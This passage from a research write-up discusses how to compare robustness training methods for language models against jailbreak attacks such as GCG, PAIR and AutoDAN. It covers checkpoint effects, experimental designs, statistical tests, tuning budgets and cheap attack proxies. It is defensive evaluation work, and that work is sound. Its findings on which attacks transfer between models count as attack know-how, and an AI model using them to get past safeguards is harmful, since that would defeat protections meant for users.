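Every released checkpoint, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, comes from one pretraining run. If two groups started from models pretrained on the same data in different runs and tuned the same way, the difference between their models would have a standard deviation of almost 5 points (3.44 × √2) before either group applied a robustness training method. When methods start from different checkpoints, a lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, even if the checkpoints look closely related.

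Tuning can affect robustness much more than the pretraining run did in Chang and colleagues' study. Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B v1.5 share a pretrained model, yet GCG's success rates on them differ by more than 55 percentage points.

If two methods start from the same checkpoint, the pretraining run can change their ranking only if it affects the two methods differently. Chang and colleagues did not measure this effect, since none of their models received robustness training. Their 23.4% is the rate at which comparisons of single models misrank data recipes. The rate at which a new pretraining run would reverse a ranking of methods is unknown and could be much lower.

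Their results on attacks are closer to what robustness papers do. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Researchers who pick their strongest attack on one checkpoint may therefore be testing that checkpoint's particular weakness. Methods such as R2D2, which generate attacks against the model during training, could also fit the defence to the weaknesses of one run, though nobody has tested this. That would help the model being trained but would be little evidence of how well the method works on another.

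People who deploy a released model have less reason to worry. All copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct come from the same run, so a result on that checkpoint applies to the weights they use. The high correlation within a run also suggests that a small change, such as repeating the tuning with the examples in a different order, will leave most weak points in place. But that correlation does not show that Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct v0.1 have the same weak points just because they share a pretrained model, since they were tuned quite differently.

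The size of the effect in larger models is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion parameters because comparing larger runs takes a lot of compute, and they cite a project in which each 7-billion-parameter run took about 15,000 GPU-hours. They measured how often models gave any answer other than a refusal, but the automatic judge often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, while an audit against human labels suggests about 27.8%. This error probably affects the correlations less than the percentages, since the human labels gave a similar gap between pairs.

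### Pretrained models that match after tuning

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that two starting checkpoints that refuse equally often may respond differently to further training. They made six copies of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material described harmful scenarios and contained unsafe draft answers with critiques of them.

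All six copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, their scores on refusals, instruction-following and general ability were within about one point of each other. Lu and colleagues then gave the copies preference tuning for helpfulness, which tends to reduce refusals, and measured how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell on plain harmful requests. In a second experiment, they replaced the preference tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task.

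| Model and further training | Refusal lost, web text last | Refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, preference tuning | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| OLMo-2-1B, reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Pythia-1B, preference tuning | 25.3 points | 10.5 points |

The two OLMo copies learned the arithmetic task equally well, so the copy that kept more refusals had not simply learned less. The Pythia result is weaker evidence because the two Pythia models started with different refusal rates.

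The timing of the safety text mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy trained on it first. The gap between the copies was 16 to 19 points on the two other sets of requests.

In these experiments, checkpoints with equal refusal rates responded differently to further training, so matching starting checkpoints by untreated ASR may not ensure that the same robustness training helps them equally. But the training was meant to improve helpfulness or arithmetic, and the researchers measured lost refusals, without any jailbreak attack. Robustness training is meant to increase refusals, and the copy that loses them more slowly need not gain them faster.

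The copy that ended on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier's ratings showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

The effect shrank when the last 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of pretraining. Averaged over the three sets of requests, the advantage of ending on safety text was 9.1 points when those tokens were about 1% of the earlier pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at 0.0125%, which corresponds to 4 trillion tokens of earlier pretraining. If only the share matters, a developer would need to end a 4-trillion-token pretraining run with roughly 4 to 40 billion tokens of safety text to see a comparable effect.

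## What must a comparison do to credit the method?

Researchers can credit a method for a lower attack success rate (ASR) only if they have ruled out the other differences between the models as explanations. They can choose from four designs, each of which rules out more than the one before but takes more resources.

### Comparing released models as found

The easiest comparison is to download finished models and run the same attacks on all of them. This shows which model is hardest to break, but it can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the starting checkpoints differ too.

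Even models from one developer can differ in more than the training method being compared. The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from several stages of training its open OLMo 3 models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve of them, all with 7 billion parameters, on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, the final Instruct model to 3.9%, and the final Think model, which reasons at length before answering, to 7.6%. The confidence interval for the gap between the two final models excludes zero, so the gap is probably real. But those models also had different training data and objectives, so we can't attribute the gap to the reasoning training.

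### Retraining every rival on one checkpoint

Training every method from the same checkpoint cancels the checkpoint effect, but the ranking may not hold on another checkpoint or with other settings.

The ranking of methods may also depend on the random seed used in training. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports results from repeating the same fine-tuning with different seeds. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1 at 8 billion parameters, but from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70 billion. The developers kept the best run at each size, which is sensible when building a model, but in a comparison of methods it would favour whichever method had more runs.

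### Crossing methods with checkpoints

A crossed design identifies a method's average advantage over several checkpoints and, with repeated training runs, how much the advantage varies.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Follow the Gradient*, although they compared ways of filtering training data, not robustness training methods. They wanted to find harmless-looking examples in the Tülu 3 data that weaken refusals. For each one, they estimated how training on it would change a model's weights, then removed the 20% whose changes most resembled those caused by unsafe answers. They named the remaining data SafeTulu.

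They trained four models on five versions of the data with three seeds each, for a total of 60 runs. The table shows GCG's average success rate in percent.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Filtered by a language-model judge | Filtered by an older gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
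| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu has the lowest ASR on all four models. The judge and the older gradient method each beat the other on two models, so a study with only one model could have ranked either one higher.

The design does not show why a method's effect varies between starting models. SafeTulu lowered attack success rate (ASR) by 10.7 points on Qwen and 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, but the two models differ in size, pretraining data and developer, and ASR on the Llama model was already low.

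### Building the starting checkpoints

The strongest design would measure the effect of existing safety tuning, but no published study appears to have used it. Researchers would tune one pretrained model with and without safety data, then apply every robustness method to both versions, keeping an untreated copy of each. If a method gains 40 points on the version without safety data and 15 on the other, the safety data caused the 25-point difference, apart from noise. Comparing two methods on both versions would also show whether the safety data changes their ranking. The results might not hold for another pretrained model, so the experiment is worth repeating on several.

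Tülu 3's training data is public and sorted by purpose, so the safety data can be left out. Safety and non-compliance prompts make up 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts in supervised fine-tuning (12%) and 63,695 of the 425,145 in the preference-tuning pool (15%). When the developers removed the safety data from supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model, its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. No other benchmark score changed by more than 2 points.

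A score of 74.7 is still about the same as the 75.2 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The remaining data probably still teaches refusal, since it includes 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4. A checkpoint with little refusal tuning would need stricter filtering. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, filtered OLMo 3's instruction data this way, removing every example derived from one of the safety datasets and every reply that opens with a refusal. It then added short harmless requests, because its own safety data paired short task requests almost only with refusals. Without that step, a model might learn to refuse commands in general, as R2D2 did.

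Researchers would have to settle several other details:

- Removing data also makes the training set smaller. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, removing a random 20% changed GCG's success rate by up to 4 points. Ordinary conversations could replace the missing safety examples. Chang and colleagues did something similar when they swapped Tülu 3's safety data for the same number of examples from other public safety datasets.
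- Tülu 3's safety data includes ready-made jailbreak prompts as well as direct requests. A third version, tuned only on direct requests, would separate learning to refuse from practice against jailbreaks.
- Both versions should go through the same stages before robustness training. Tülu 3 8B's safety average fell from 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference tuning and 85.5 after reinforcement learning. On harmful prompts from a test called WildJailbreak, *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a decline from 80.9 to 69.1 for the 7B Instruct model but a rise from 23.4 to 39.0 for the Think model.

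Supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3 8B took six hours on 32 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours for each version of the data. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model would take much less compute.

### Analysing the results

The simplest analysis subtracts one method's ASR from the other's on each checkpoint and treats each difference as one observation. The four differences between SafeTulu and the full data are 10.7, 7.7, 7.0 and 4.7 points. Their mean is 7.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 11.4.

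Attacking each model with thousands of prompts would not narrow that interval much, because its width depends mainly on the number of models. The predicted range for a fifth model is even wider, from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 16. SafeTulu's average advantage is therefore well supported, but SafeTulu might not help the next model. Both ranges assume that the four models are a random sample and that the differences follow a bell curve.

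A mixed model, which estimates average effects and their spread together, can use the individual answers. To compare methods A and B, write the log-odds that an attack with prompt i succeeds on checkpoint b as

log-odds = α + u(b) + w(i) + [δ + v(b)] × z

where z is 0 for method A and 1 for method B, and α is the average log-odds under A. The random intercept u(b) allows some checkpoints to be easier to break than others, and w(i) does the same for prompts. The average difference between the methods is δ, and a negative value favours B. The random slope v(b) is how far the difference on checkpoint b departs from that average, so its spread measures the method-by-checkpoint interaction. With only one training run per method and checkpoint, v(b) also absorbs luck in training. Repeated runs allow a separate term for it.

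The analysis can include the untreated ASR as a covariate, a measured property that may explain part of the variation. This replaces δ with δ + λ × [x(b) − x̄], where x(b) is the log-odds of the untreated ASR and x̄ is its average over the checkpoints. If λ is not zero, the difference between the methods depends on how safe the checkpoint was before treatment.

The outcome should be the ASR after training, not the gain. If chance makes an untreated ASR 5 points too high, it also makes the gain 5 points too high, so the two would correlate even if training worked equally well everywhere. Measuring the untreated ASR on separate prompts also helps. But no covariate can make up for a weak design. The six model copies that Lu and colleagues trained refused almost equally often but still responded differently to further training.

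With few checkpoints, we can do little more than guess the spread of v(b) and the value of λ. A sign test needs fewer assumptions because it counts only which method wins on each checkpoint. The arithmetic is the same as for prompts whose result changes after training. If neither method is better, the chance that the same method wins on all n checkpoints is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

| Checkpoints | p-value if one method wins on all | p-value if it loses on one |
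|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

To reach the usual 5% threshold on a sign test, a study needs at least six checkpoints if the method wins on all of them, and at least nine if it loses on one. SafeTulu's four wins give p = 0.125 on this test and about 0.01 on the test based on the size of the differences. The sign test doesn't use size, so it misses some real effects, but a single extreme result can't distort it.

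The calculation also assumes that the checkpoints are independent, but checkpoints that share a pretrained model are not independent, at least when their later tuning is similar. Chang and colleagues could identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from every time, using the pattern of prompts that broke it. With 50 random prompts, they could do so in 98% of cases.

Two of the six checkpoints that Fu and Wang used, Vicuna-7B v1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, descend from pretrained Llama 2. A method that won on all six would have p = 0.031 if these two counted separately and p = 0.0625 if they counted as one. The right value is probably in between, because the two were tuned very differently and CAT and ER-CAT rank in opposite orders on them. In a mixed model, an extra random effect for the pretrained model would account for their shared origin.

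### Who gets to tune, and where

A method can perform poorly on one checkpoint because its settings were chosen on another. Fu and Wang tested alternative values of the attack radius and the penalty weight only on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. A penalty weight of 0.6 gave Vicuna its unusually high GCG success rate, but it gave Qwen2.5 the lowest rate of the six weights tested (14.2%). Much of that difference may be noise, but the results give no reason to expect one weight to suit every checkpoint.

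Using a method's published settings unchanged is still a legitimate test, because it shows what a developer would get from the defaults. Tuning the settings for each checkpoint shows what the method can achieve, and the two tests may rank methods differently.

Tuning on each checkpoint is fair only if every method gets the same tuning budget. Trying more settings tends to improve the best result even when the settings make no difference. Suppose repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is within the range implied by Reddy and colleagues' GCG runs. The best of six runs would then look almost 4 points better than a typical run, so a method tuned with six runs would appear to beat an identical one trained once.

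Retraining the chosen setting with a new seed and testing it on new prompts removes the inflation in its score that comes from picking the best of several settings. Researchers also need to decide whether an equal tuning budget means the same number of settings or the same compute. R2D2 takes far more compute per run than CAT, so trying the same number of settings gives R2D2 far more compute in total, while matching total compute leaves few R2D2 settings to try.

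### The cost objection and cheap proxies

Some robustness training is fast enough to tune on every starting model. According to the running times Fu and Wang report, training all six checkpoints with both CAT and ER-CAT takes about three hours in total. Trying six settings for each method on each checkpoint would take about 18 hours on the same hardware.

Attacking the 72 resulting models would take much more compute. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, which is separate from their critique of safety evaluations, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute such attacks take and looked for a substitute that needs less. They attacked 33 open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests and six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. They tried 727 attack prompts for each request and counted the attack as successful if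 any of them worked. Two judges had to agree that an answer was harmful.

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end GPU, or about 144 hours per model. Beyer and colleagues tested three faster proxies. Plain harmful requests and prefilling took about one second per request, and an embedding-space attack took about five.

The proxies ranked models well. Across six model families, the rank correlation between success on plain requests and success of the full set was 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The other two proxies reached 0.79 and 0.90. Among variants of Llama-3-8B, plain requests again ranked the models at least as well as the other two.

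Plain requests were much worse at predicting the actual ASR, because they rarely succeeded except on very weak models. The linear correlation was only 0.62 among the Llama-3 variants. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding-space attack ranked the models better, since a robust model may comply with none of so few plain requests.

Beyer and colleagues also checked whether the proxies could track robustness during training. They applied circuit breaker training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for between 1 and 300 steps and found that the attack success rate on the proxies generally rose and fell with the rate on the full set. Continuous adversarial training showed a similar pattern, but they tested only four checkpoints. These results are the most useful ones for tuning, which requires choosing among versions of one model.

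The evidence is weaker for choosing between methods, because some methods lower a proxy's ASR without resisting attacks equally well. In Yu and colleagues' study, refusal tuning on Llama-3 beat ReFAT on plain requests but did far worse under GCG, so a researcher relying on plain requests would have picked the wrong method.

A high correlation over 33 models of very different strength also doesn't guarantee the right order for two similar ones. Beyer and colleagues note that their results need checking on larger models and other attacks. None of their six attacks was designed against a particular defence.

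The proxies are therefore best for choosing settings, with the full attacks reserved for the final comparison. Screening all 72 models with plain requests and the embedding-space attack would take about 36 GPU-hours, compared with more than 10,000 for the full set of attacks. Only the best version of each method on each checkpoint would then need the full set, which would take about 1,700 GPU-hours for 12 models. Testing on 100 requests would cut that to under 600. The screening should also include harmless requests, to catch over-refusal.

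### What to report

Readers can check most of these points for themselves if a paper reports the following:

- The exact starting checkpoint of every model, including downloaded rivals, with its version number. "Mistral-7B" is not enough.
- The system prompt and chat template used in training and in testing.
- The untreated ASR and usefulness of each starting checkpoint, including over-refusal, measured with the same attacks, judge and number of attempts as the trained models.
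- Results for each checkpoint separately, with the number of training runs behind each figure.
- The checkpoint on which each setting was tuned, and how many settings each method, including the rivals, was allowed to try.
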